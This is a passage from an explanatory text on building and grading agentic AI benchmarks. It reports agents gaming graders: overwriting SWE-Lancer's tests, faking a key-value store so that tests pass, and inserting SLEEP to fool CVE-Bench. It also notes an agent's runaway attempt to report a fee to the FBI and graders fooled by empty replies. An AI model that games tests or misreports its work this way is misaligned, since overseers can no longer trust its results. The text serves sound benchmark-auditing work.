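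The weighted average can give very different models the same score. A model that scores 95% on the three smaller parts and 60% on the two larger ones gets 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60, or 70.5. A model that scores 80% on the smaller parts and about 66% on the larger ones gets the same total, but would probably be the better choice for long tasks.

Checking whether a function call has the expected form works well when the request alone determines the right call. In real work, the right call often depends on facts the agent must first look up. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on order 1182. If the test contains only this request and a refund function, calling the function with that order number is correct. If the test also includes a shop policy that allows refunds only within 30 days and a database showing that the customer bought the item 45 days ago, the same call is a mistake. The agent should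 check the date and refuse the refund.

A grader can also fail an agent that completes its task. An agent that is supposed to change a delivery address may use the wrong field name in its first call, read the error message and correct the name. The customer gets exactly what they asked for, but a grader that compares the first call with an answer key would fail the agent. It could also fail an agent that uses two functions where the test's author expected one.

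Other tests therefore score the final state. τ-bench, which simulates customer service, compares the database at the end of a conversation with the one that a correct solution would leave. WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, can check whether the requested change appears on the site. Scoring the final state allows different routes to the same result, but it misses harm that doesn't change that state. For example, an agent could read one customer's address to another without altering the database. A thorough test also searches the record of actions for calls that should never occur.

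Tests of tool use also test planning when there are many tools. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) requires models to find and combine tools from a very large collection. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77% of the tasks right, and most other models scored below 60%. A model can fail such a task by not finding the right tool, combining tools in the wrong order or calling one incorrectly. To tell these failures apart, a tester could rerun failed tasks with only the necessary tools, then with the correct order supplied as well. If the model still fails with both kinds of help, incorrect calls are a likely cause.

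Stanford AIMS Lab's *BFCL* page provides some evidence about whether the leaderboard's questions measure one ability. The lab fitted a Rasch model, a form of item response theory that gives each AI model a single ability score. For a random pair of answers held out from the fitting, one correct and one incorrect, the Rasch model gives the correct answer the higher probability of being right 90% of the time.

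That is a good prediction, but it does not rule out a second ability, because much of the accuracy can come from knowing which questions are harder and which models are better overall. Huang and colleagues' one-ability model predicted 84.7% of answers correctly, but a two-ability model did better. To find out whether tool use is one ability, someone would have to compare one-ability and two-ability models on the leaderboard's data.

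### Persistence

Persistence means working effectively towards a goal throughout a long task, including after something goes wrong. Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs published in 2025, gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent orders stock, sets prices, collects the takings and pays a fee of $2 a day. Each action is simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). The score is the agent's net worth at the end. Its successor, Vending-Bench 2, scores the bank balance after a simulated year.

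In the original tests, even models that usually made a profit had runs that collapsed after they misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, then treated the continuing daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. Andon Labs found no clear connection between these breakdowns and when the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) filled up, so a full context window was probably not the main cause.

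Profit is an imperfect measure of persistence because it also depends on business sense. An agent that negotiates a low price in the first month and then stops ordering may finish with more money than one that runs the machine steadily but pays too much for its stock. The tester can reduce this problem by also recording the day on which sales stop and the share of runs still operating normally at the end of each month. Averages alone are not enough, since a set of steady runs could have the same mean as a set with one very profitable run and nine failures.

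Injecting errors gives a more direct test of recovery. The tester makes a tool return an error, removes a file or changes a record partway through a task, then compares the results with runs without the fault. If an agent succeeds in 80% of normal runs and 56% of runs with a fault, it keeps 56/80, or 70%, of its normal success rate. The fault must leave the task solvable and should occur at the same point for each agent. Choosing only runs in which the agent was already doing well would make recovery look easier than it is.

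Recovering from mistakes has a large effect on long tasks. Suppose two agents each make a serious mistake in 1% of their steps, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the task. An agent that never corrects its mistakes completes 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of tasks with 100 steps. An agent that corrects four out of five lowers its rate of uncorrected mistakes to 0.2% and completes 82%. A test that scores steps separately would give both agents the same result.

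A third approach is to vary how many steps or tokens the agent may use and plot its success rate against that budget. Suppose success is 40% with 50 steps, 55% with 100 and 56% with 200. The second 50 steps help the agent much more than the next 100. It is also useful to compare longer attempts with repeated short ones. If each fresh 50-step attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, at least one of two attempts will succeed 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). Two short attempts would then be better than one long one, provided that somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. Fresh attempts won't help if the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others.

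The number of steps an agent takes does not measure its persistence. In *PlanBench-XL*, Qwen3-14B took nearly 36 turns on average and solved less than 1% of tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took about 20 turns.

### The constant-failure-rate model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how success declines as tasks get longer. It uses data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on agents' success at 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning. The length of a task is the time a person needs for it. Ord's model assumes that for every minute of human working time the task contains, the agent has the same chance of failing. The probability of success at length *t* is then

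*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the agent's "half-life", the length at which it succeeds half the time. If *h* is one hour, the agent succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks. A two-hour task is like two one-hour tasks in a row, so it succeeds at 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. For an 80% chance, the task must be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.322, times as long as the half-life, which is about 19 minutes. For a 99% chance, it must take a person less than a minute.

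One reason to expect this pattern is that a long task may have many parts, all of which must succeed. The model would also explain why an agent that can do a day's work cannot necessarily do two days' work, since a 50% chance of success on each day becomes a 25% chance of success on both. Ord took the pattern as indirect evidence that agents were not good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The first comparisons with data were encouraging. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks, so the model predicts an 80% success rate on 19-minute tasks. METR's estimate for 80% was 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Across six agents, he judged by eye that his curve fitted about as well as METR's, which has two adjustable parameters where his has one. People's success rate fell more slowly than the model predicts. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour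 tasks, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at correcting mistakes, or the graph may combine people of very different ability.

By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, discusses a new analysis that used a Weibull curve, which can be written as

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^κ)

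If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant and the formula is the same as before. If κ is below 1, the rate appears to fall as the task goes on. The estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. For a half-life of one hour, the three values of κ give these predictions:

| κ | Length for 80% success | Success at 2 hours | Success at 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 19 minutes | 25% | 0.4% |
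| 0.6 (typical AI agent) | 9 minutes | 35% | 9% |
| 0.37 (people) | 3 minutes | 41% | 22% |

Assuming a constant rate therefore overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. The Weibull curve is also uncertain at the extremes. METR's curve fits the data slightly better overall, but the Weibull curve's estimate of the task length for 99% success is one-twentieth of METR's. The data contain too little information about such high success rates to show which estimate is right.

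### Does the failure rate really fall?

A curve of success against task length cannot show that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Zhao (2026) proves this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*.

Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of four hours, the other half have a half-life of 30 minutes, and the failure rate is constant within every task. Average success is about 55% at one hour, 38% at two hours and 25% at four. A single constant rate fitted to the one-hour result would predict 30% at two hours and 9% at four. The overall failure rate seems to fall only because most of the successes at four hours come from the tasks with the longer half-life. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

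Repeated runs provide some of the missing information. Two runs of the same task both succeed 50% of the time if an agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, but only 25% of the time if it has an even chance on every task. Zhao used this difference to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence that failure rates fall as a task goes on. For some of the strongest models, they seemed to rise. When Zhao compared runs from different batches, failure rates seemed to rise for all five leading models in the older dataset and three of five in the newer one. But when the analysis included only tasks whose length came from timing people, they did not seem to rise for any of the ten leading models in the newer dataset.

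Even this analysis assumes that the beginning of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same length. Zhao tested the assumption with chains of arithmetic in which each result is the input for the next step. Qwen3-8B tried 100 chains, each in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, and ran each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96.

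Longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the loss for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. A longer task can thus make its own early steps harder, and multiplying the success rates of short tasks then overestimates success on the longer one. These were arithmetic problems without tools, so the effect may be larger or smaller for agents.

Zhao also compared the two halves of the long chains. If the failure rate stayed constant or fell, success over all 48 steps should be at least the square of success over the first 24. In the first experiment, it averaged about 50 points below that, so for at least some chains the failures were concentrated in the second half.

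Ord's model remains useful for rough estimates near an agent's half-life, but it cannot explain why agents fail. To find out why, testers should record whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, using short and long tasks that start the same way. They should also record later corrections, because a run that is wrong at one checkpoint may be correct at the next.

### Knowing when to stop

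Persistence is useful only if further effort can help. Kokel and colleagues cite a study of travel planning in which GPT-4 Turbo got stuck in a loop in more than 30% of its failed plans, repeating an invalid action even after being told it was invalid. A tester can count how often an agent repeats a failed action when nothing relevant has changed, such as trying again to open a file that does not exist. That condition matters because some retries are sensible. For example, trying again may well work after a website times out.

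A tester can check whether an agent stops at the right time by pairing each solvable task with an impossible version that looks similar. For instance, one version of a data task includes the required file and the other does not. Suppose agent A finishes 40 of 50 solvable tasks and correctly stops on 5 of 50 impossible ones, while agent B finishes 36 and stops on 45. An ordinary benchmark, which contains only solvable tasks, would rank A higher. Most users would prefer B, because A wastes time or invents a result on nearly every impossible task. The test still needs solvable tasks, because an agent that always gives up would get a perfect score on the impossible ones.

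When an agent decides to stop can also be informative. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measures this with survival analysis, using episodes of up to 20 steps that an agent can end early by making a claim. It tracks the share of agents still going at each step and the average number of steps before a claim, counting 20 for agents that never make one. If two of ten agents claim at step 5, three at step 10 and five never do, the average is 14. Claiming early is a failure in that study, but stopping early on an impossible task would be a success, so a tester should draw separate curves for solvable and impossible tasks.

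Stopping at the right time also depends on planning. An agent that cannot tell whether a goal is reachable has no good basis for giving up, and the ability to tell hardly improved with size in Huang and colleagues' models. If their result also holds for larger agents, better tool use and more steps might mainly make agents spend longer failing at impossible tasks.

### One construct or several

Measures of planning, tool use and persistence would support treating agency as a single construct if models that did better on one also did better on the others, even after controlling for general capability. None of these studies measured all three in the same models, so the current evidence is incomplete.

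Evidence that two tests measure separate abilities has to come from models that rank differently on them, or from a change that improves one score but not the other. Huang and colleagues found the second kind of evidence within planning, since model size and written reasoning improved one ability much more than the other. A difference in average scores is not enough. Patil and colleagues found that models do better on single calls than on long tasks, but this may only mean that long tasks are harder. If every model lost 40 points between the two, the models would keep the same order and the scores would correlate perfectly.

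A direct study would use at least two tests of each component, made by different researchers and in different formats, on a few dozen models of similar general capability. The formats must vary because two tests that both require strictly formatted output could correlate for that reason alone. If two planning tests correlated at 0.7 with each other and at 0.3 with the tests of tool use and persistence, that would be good evidence that planning is partly separate from the other two. If all the correlations were about 0.7, a single ability would explain them more simply.

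Even if all three scores moved together, that might be because developers were improving all three skills at once, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" case. A single score would also be little help in working out why an agent failed.

If the scores measure separate abilities, "agency" is a name for their combination, and testers need to justify how they combine them. An average assumes that strength in one ability can offset weakness in another, but in many tasks it doesn't, because the agent has to find a workable plan, call the tools correctly and keep going until the end. Suppose one agent's chances of doing these are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another's are 0.7 for each. Both average 0.7, but if the three are independent, the first agent completes 24% of tasks and the second completes 34%. Independence is doubtful, as Zhao's experiment shows for steps in a long task, so component scores are safer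 for diagnosing failures than for predicting how often an agent will finish whole tasks.

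## Building agentic tasks and graders that mean what they say

Every test of an agent assumes that the task requires the ability being tested and that the grader recognises a correct result. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, checked these assumptions in ten widely used agentic benchmarks and found flawed tasks in seven and flawed graders in seven.

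### Task validity and outcome validity

Task validity requires that an agent with the target ability can complete the task, and that no shortcut lets an agent without it succeed. Outcome validity requires that the grader accepts correct results and rejects wrong ones.

Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest flight from Oslo to Rome on 3 May and write the price, €89, in a file. If a previous run left its file behind, the agent can copy the price without searching. If the airline's website is down, no agent can find the price. Both are faults in the task. The grader is faulty if it only checks whether the file contains "89", because a file listing every number from 1 to 500 would pass. It is also faulty if it rejects "89 euros" because it accepts only "€89.00", a format the task never mentioned.

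One flaw broke both kinds of validity in τ-bench, the simulation of customer service. In 38% of its airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, the customer asks for something the agent must refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The grader counts these tasks as successes if the database is unchanged. An agent that sends only empty replies therefore passes all of them and scores 38% on the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. It can pass without knowing the ticketing rules, and the grader counts a conversation as a success even if the customer got no answer.

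Deleting these tasks would make the test worse, because a real agent has to know when to refuse. A better fix is to require the agent to tell the customer that it cannot change the ticket, so that an agent that does nothing fails. Pairing each such request with one the agent should grant would also catch an agent that refuses everyone. Tests of persistence pair solvable tasks with impossible ones in a similar way.

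### The checklist

Zhu and colleagues collected 17 agentic benchmarks that leading AI developers had used or that had won academic awards. They compiled a 43-item checklist from these benchmarks, earlier reports of flaws and their own experience. The printable version, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, has 10 items on task validity, 20 on outcome validity and 13 on reporting. An assessor gives each applicable item one point or zero.

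The items on task validity cover the following:

- Tools. The benchmark should specify software versions and make sure that outside services stay available. If a service fails, the run should stop or handle the error. Otherwise a website's rate limit looks like a failure by the agent, as happened in WebArena.
- Leftovers. Nothing from one run should survive into the next. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast programs for graphics chips, left correct answers in the chip's memory, and submitted programs could read them.
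- Isolation. The agent should have no access to the answers or the tests.
- Stability. The environment should not change after release, which rules out live websites.
- Solvability. People should check the reference answers and confirm that each task can be solved. An "oracle solver", a program that completes every task automatically, helps to demonstrate this.
- Exploits. Designers should run pilot tests and investigate odd results. If agents consistently fail easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible. If they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

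The items on outcome validity depend on the type of grader:

| Grader | How it can go wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching | It rejects a correct answer in other words, or finds "63 minutes" in "not 63 minutes" | Equivalent wording, negation, and answers that list every possibility |
| Model as judge | It makes mistakes, contradicts itself or follows instructions hidden in the answer | Accuracy, consistency, agreement with people, and resistance to manipulation |
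| Software tests | They miss a bug, or fail at random | Review by people, the share of the code that the tests exercise, and repeatability |
| Fuzz testing (running a program on many generated inputs) | The inputs do not expose the error | Variety of inputs, and whether they affect the output |
| Comparison of final states | It recognises only one of several correct results, or overlooks damage elsewhere | Every acceptable state, including parts the agent should leave alone |
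| Answer matching | It assumes a format that the task does not state, or rewards a guess | Stated format, and low odds of guessing correctly |
| Quality score | The agent raises the score without doing the work | Whether anything other than good work raises it |

Fuzz testing can pass an incorrect program if the test inputs don't vary enough. For example, the function relu, common in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. If a grader tests a program for relu only on negative numbers, a program that always returns zero will pass, even with a million inputs.

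Under the reporting items, designers should estimate the effect of any flaws they cannot avoid, and publish confidence intervals, human results and the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. For at least seven of the ten audited benchmarks, the designers had not reported a trivial agent's score, although it takes almost no effort to obtain and would have revealed τ-bench's problem at once.

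### What the audit found

Zhu and colleagues designed experiments to estimate how much particular flaws could distort scores:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the tests | A score of 100% with no task solved |
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | Empty replies pass the requests that should be refused | A score of 38% for doing nothing |
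| KernelBench (graphics-chip programs) | Fuzz testing varies the numbers but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
| OSWorld (computer use, Chrome tasks) | The grader relies on websites that have changed | 28 points too low |
| WebArena (simulated websites) | Loose text matching and an unreliable model judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |

SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP archive. An agent without the password could still list the archive's contents and replace them, for instance with a test that only checks whether 1 equals 1. Zhu and colleagues report errors of up to 100% in relative terms, which here means that every pass in a perfect score could be false.

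*AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a plain-language summary of the audit, describes a WebArena task in which the agent had to calculate how long a route would take. The correct answer was 63 minutes. The agent answered "45 + 8 minutes", which comes to 53, and WebArena's judge marked it correct.

Only some of these figures describe errors in published scores. The SWE-Lancer result shows what an agent could do, and the audit gives no evidence that the models on its leaderboard had done it. The KernelBench figure comes from re-examining programs that researchers had already reported as correct, so it describes a real overestimate. The OSWorld figure is also based on a real agent. Changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, and the grader rejected the agent's correct work.

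A good result on the checklist is weak evidence that a benchmark is sound. SWE-bench Verified received all ten points for task validity. It also received the point for verified test cases, although the assessors noted that the paper mentions no verification process. In the main text, the assessors criticise WebArena for lacking evidence of its judge's accuracy, but in the appendix they award it the point for providing that evidence. Two people should score each checklist item separately and write down their evidence, then resolve their differences.

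### Repairing CVE-Bench

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, a benchmark some of them had helped build. It tests whether agents can exploit real security flaws in web applications. One attack it covers is time-based SQL injection, in which an attacker alters a database query so that the database pauses if a guess about its contents is right. A slow reply confirms the guess, so the attacker can work out the contents by guessing repeatedly.

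The grader searched the database's log for SLEEP, the command that causes the pause. But a query can contain this word without the database executing the command, so agents could pass by adding SLEEP anywhere in a query. This flaw inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

Another attack makes the web application send a request to a forbidden server. The grader checked whether anything had contacted that server. In trial runs, agents passed this check so consistently that the researchers suspected a bug. They found that the agent could contact the server directly because both were on the same network. When they blocked direct requests, success rates fell by 10%.

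In both cases, the grader checked for a trace that a successful attack would leave, but the agent could leave that trace without carrying out the attack. For the injection, a designer could instead hide a random string in the database and require the agent to report it. Zhu and colleagues report that the improvements overall reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points, which cybersecurity experts confirmed.

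### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-bench shows how hard it is to keep a benchmark valid, even with careful design. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified to remove tasks from the original that were impossible to complete, and it became a standard measure of coding agents. Zhu and colleagues cite a study that added further tests and found that agents had passed 5.2% of the Verified tasks without a correct patch. The stricter tests changed 24% of the top 50 positions on the leaderboard.

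OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, citing flawed tests and contamination (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Contamination is a risk for any test built from public code. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. As in the older benchmark, a program collects the tasks from the history of software projects, and hidden tests grade the result.

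Scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI audited this benchmark too. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of the flagged tasks followed:

- AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish a request that a programmer could reasonably interpret from one that lacked necessary information. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This process marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
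- Five experienced software engineers examined each task and formed their own opinion before they saw the automated analysis. They marked 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. It identified four kinds of fault. Suppose the request is to add a function that exports sales records as a spreadsheet file:

- Overly strict tests demand details that the request does not mention. For example, they might fail any solution whose internal helper function is not called `write_rows`.
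- An underspecified prompt omits a requirement that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer, such as semicolons between columns.
- Low-coverage tests check too little. They might confirm that a file exists without looking at the records in it.
- A misleading prompt contradicts the tests. It might ask for the newest records first when the tests expect the oldest first.

Low-coverage tests make scores too high, while the other three faults usually make them too low. The engineers and the agents differed most on low coverage. It was the most common label among the engineers for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and among the agents for 4.1%. An incomplete fix that passes the tests is easy to miss because nothing visibly goes wrong.

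The 30% estimate could be too low or too high. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, and some of those may be broken. On the other hand, the engineers reviewed only suspicious tasks, so we don't know how often they would call an ordinary task broken. Mixing some unflagged tasks into the review would have shown this.

OpenAI's numbers also imply that models were passing many broken tasks. If 249 of the 731 tasks are broken, 482 are sound. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587, so at least 105 of its passes are on broken tasks. Low-coverage tests can explain at most about 69 of these, since that is how many tasks the engineers faulted mainly for low coverage. That leaves at least 36 or so passes on tasks whose main fault should have made them harder. The model may have followed the same conventions as the original programmer, guessed well, or seen the accepted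 code during training. When a model meets a requirement it wasn't given, an auditor should check for contamination.

OpenAI attributes many of the faults to the source of the tasks. In open-source projects, contributors and maintainers often settle the details in a long discussion, and the tests they write check one particular change. The written issue was not meant to be a complete specification for someone outside the project.

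Adding every detail to the request makes strict tests fairer but the task less realistic. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) shows an instruction from SWE-Bench Pro that runs to 6,008 characters and mentions about 39 names from the code. An agent given such an instruction has less to work out than a programmer normally would. Snorkel AI instead uses short requests and has a "validation agent" write tests of the software's behaviour that adapt to each submitted solution. This allows for different software designs, but because the tests vary between submissions, the benchmark's designers have to show that the validation agent is equally strict with all of them.

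### Reward hacking

Faults like these matter more when an agent can search for them. Reward hacking means getting a passing score without doing the intended task, and it does not require intent to deceive. An agent that tries many changes and keeps whatever raises its score may simply come across a weakness in the grader.

Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, reports an example from Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who also worked on the checklist. A coding agent sped up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values under names, by a factor of about six. The new version passed its tests but no longer stored data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each one when the benchmark requested it. For instance, if the test always saved 7 × *n* under the name *n*, the program could return 84 for the name 12 without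 having saved anything.

Stoica and his colleagues distinguish two gaps that lead to such results. The "requirement gap" covers everything people want from a system but don't put in writing. Here, nobody wrote that the database must store whatever values users supply. The "model gap" arises when real use differs from the conditions the tests assume, as it does here because users' values are unpredictable. Closing one gap may leave the other open. Random test values would have exposed this shortcut, but a program that kept everything in temporary memory could still pass and then lose the data when the computer restarted.

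Isolating the grader prevents an agent from altering the tests, as in SWE-Lancer, or reading the answers, as in KernelBench. It would not have helped with the database, because the agent had changed only the program it was supposed to improve. Catching that kind of hack requires more realistic tests. Lorica recommends keeping some of them out of the development loop so that the agent cannot tailor its solution to them.

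Checking intermediate results can also help. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, includes a task on analysing light scattered by graphene. The agent has to fit a curve to each peak in a spectrum and calculate a ratio that indicates defects in the material. PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that a script that only read off the peaks' heights got the ratio right in all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks, so the guide's grader also checks the fitted values for each peak.

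Whether the script was cheating depends on what the task is meant to measure. A laboratory that needs only the ratio might accept the quicker method if it also works on real spectra, but in a test of curve fitting it is a shortcut. If the method matters, the task instructions should specify it. Otherwise, the grader will penalise agents for a reasonable choice.

Repeated attempts increase the risk further. Suppose an agent cannot solve a task, but each wrong attempt has a 10% chance of passing. If the agent gets ten independent attempts and needs only one to pass, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A grader that is good enough for a single attempt may therefore be useless for selecting the best of many.

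### Correcting a score for grader errors

If the grader's error rates are known, simple algebra gives an estimate of the true success rate. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are really correct, *t* the share of correct attempts that the grader passes, and *f* the share of wrong attempts that it passes. The observed pass rate *o* is made up of true and false passes:

*o* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*

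Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*o* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Suppose a grader passes an agent on 60% of its tasks, and the grader accepts 85% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones. The agent's true success rate is (0.60 − 0.10)/(0.85 − 0.10), or 67%, so the observed score is too low. If the grader instead accepts 30% of incorrect solutions, the true rate is (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.85 − 0.30), or 55%, so the observed score is too high. If it accepts 22.5%, the two kinds of error cancel out for this agent, but they would not for a stronger or weaker one.

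Grader errors also make models look more alike. A true difference of 10 points between two models shrinks to 7.5 points with the stricter grader in this example and to 5.5 with the more lenient one. Evaluators then need more tasks to tell the models apart.

To measure the grader's error rates, people have to judge a sample of solutions without seeing its verdicts. Sampling error in those rates makes the corrected score less certain. With 500 tasks, the observed score of 60% has a margin of error of about 4 points. If the rates of 85% and 10% each come from 100 solutions, the corrected score of 67% has a margin of about 9 points.

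The formula also assumes that the error rates apply to the agent being tested, and reward hacking undermines this assumption. Suppose further training raises the agent's observed score from 60% to 70%. Using the old error rates, we would estimate that its true success rate rose from 67% to 80%. But if the training taught it to exploit the grader, so that 40% of its wrong solutions now pass, the true rate is (0.70 − 0.40)/(0.85 − 0.40), which is still 67%, and the whole gain in the observed score comes from false passes.

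Judging a sample of the agent's own work each time is therefore safer. If the grader passes 60% of the agent's attempts, and 94.4% of the passes and 25% of the failures are actually correct, the true success rate is 0.60 × 0.944 + 0.40 × 0.25, or 67%. This calculation needs no error rates from other agents. For coding tasks, maintainers' judgements of passing patches can provide some of the evidence. Reviewers should also check failures, because otherwise the correction can only lower the score.

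### Experts, rubrics and control submissions

Recent design advice draws on much of this experience. In *How to Create a Benchmark*, published on 3 December, Steunebrink (2026) argues that tasks should have real business or industrial value and that experts in the field should write or specify them. Steunebrink also recommends tasks near the limit of what the best models can do, and results that help diagnose failures rather than only give an average.

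Having experts write the tasks addresses the main weakness of SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks came from project histories. Someone who writes the request, the reference solution and the grader together can make sure they agree. OpenAI also hopes experienced developers will build new benchmarks. Experts can still forget to mention what seems obvious to them, so a second expert should attempt the task using only the written request.

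The recommendation on difficulty has a drawback, because broken tasks also look difficult. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate tasks are broken and no model can pass them, while 27 of the 90 sound tasks are hard enough to keep. A designer who keeps every task that models fail ends up with 37 tasks, 10 of them broken, so the broken share rises from 10% to 27%. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks from daily life and work, deals with this by checking low-scoring tasks for flaws. It also tightens tasks that prove too easy.

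Finding out why an agent failed often requires reading the record of what it did. In the Hugging Face example, PyTorchKR reports that gpt-oss-120b failed 13 times. It produced no results file in 11 of those runs, and its fit was wrong in only two. The average score alone might have suggested that the model was bad at fitting curves. The sample is small, with three runs on each of eight artificial spectra, but a developer would know what to work on first.

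For work with no single right answer, such as a report, graders often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge applies one by one. Steunebrink classifies criteria on four independent axes: evaluation surface (what the judge examines), verification mechanism (how the judge checks it), scoring semantics (how the result affects the score) and criterion origin (where the requirement comes from). For example, a criterion might require that a medical summary cite only studies the agent retrieved. The evaluation surface would be the summary and the search log, and the verification mechanism would be a program that compares them. Breaking the rule could lower the score, and the requirement might come from a physician.

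*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on summarising clinical evidence, has a criterion much like this. It deducts 6 points for a fabricated citation and awards 5 for correctly stating the direction and size of an effect. The score is the points earned minus the penalties, divided by the points available, with a minimum of zero. If an agent earns all 11 points available on an item but invents one citation, its score is (11 − 6)/11, or 45%. An agent that earns 6 points and invents one citation gets zero, the same as one that writes nothing. A designer who wants diagnostic results should therefore report the penalties separately.

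Partial credit needs similar care. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), which Steunebrink uses as an example, describes 100 programming tasks written by working engineers. The graders award points for separate criteria and also include conditions that a patch must meet before a maintainer would merge it. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 67.3%, but that includes partial credit, so it doesn't mean the model completes two thirds of the tasks. On 80 of the 100 tasks, none of the seven models earned full credit in all five runs. The designers also selected the tasks for difficulty, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would do on a typical request.

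A rubric is fair only if the agent can know what the judge will demand. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, the task states every condition in the rubrics. One rubric covers the scientific goal, and another covers integrity, checking for conduct that would make a submission unreliable regardless of its reported results. In *LifeSearch*, experts specify units, dates and tolerances so that the judge doesn't have to look anything up. Where several recommendations would be reasonable, they reward a good comparison that meets the user's constraints rather than one particular choice.

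Steunebrink also recommends a pilot study that compares the judge with human experts. The study should report errors on right and wrong answers separately, because overall agreement can be misleading. If 90 of 100 pilot answers are right, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but it also passes all 10 wrong answers, a false-pass rate of 100%.

The remaining check is to give the grader control submissions, prepared answers whose correct verdict is known in advance. In Pigott's benchmark, the reference solution to every task must score 1.0. The untouched code must score 0, and so must a change that has no effect. Nearly half of the tasks have further controls:

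- An alternative solution does the task correctly in another way. If the grader rejects it, the tests are too strict.
- A lazy patch does only part of the work. If the grader accepts it, the tests cover too little.
- An adversarial patch tries to pass without doing the task. If the grader accepts it, agents may find the same trick.

Other benchmarks adapt the idea to their own tasks. *EvidenceAgentBench* gives its judge an empty answer, and the judge must mark every criterion "not met". *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a set of engineering design tasks, tests its grader with invalid designs and includes two task variants that encourage agents to attack the grader. It also has an expert reference design for each of its 16 design tasks, which shows that they can be solved.

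*AGIBenchmark* (2026), which tests agents on office work, travel and other everyday tasks, includes controls that behave carelessly. Some act on outdated information, and others repeat an action without checking whether it has already taken effect, as an agent would if it paid an invoice twice after a slow response. The benchmark also has a second scoring program that computes the expected result from the task description and the underlying data. If the two programs disagree, at least one has a bug, but both could still be based on the same misreading of the description.

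Passing all the controls does not prove that a grader is reliable. Even if it rejects 20 out of 20 wrong submissions, its false-pass rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, since a grader with that rate would reject all 20 about 5% of the time. The controls also include only the tricks their designers thought of, so they are not a random sample of wrong answers. After real agents have attempted the tasks, someone should read a sample of the passing submissions and add any new tricks to the controls.

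## Running an agentic test so that the score can be trusted

Two teams can run the same model on the same benchmark and report different scores, even if every task and grader is sound. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. The two reports used different scaffolds, and the version label of one had since changed, so after an afternoon's work the researchers still could not tell which score to cite. A score can also depend on the tools, the budget, the number of attempts, the version of the grader and, in tests of conversation, the simulated user.

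### Scaffold, cost and accuracy

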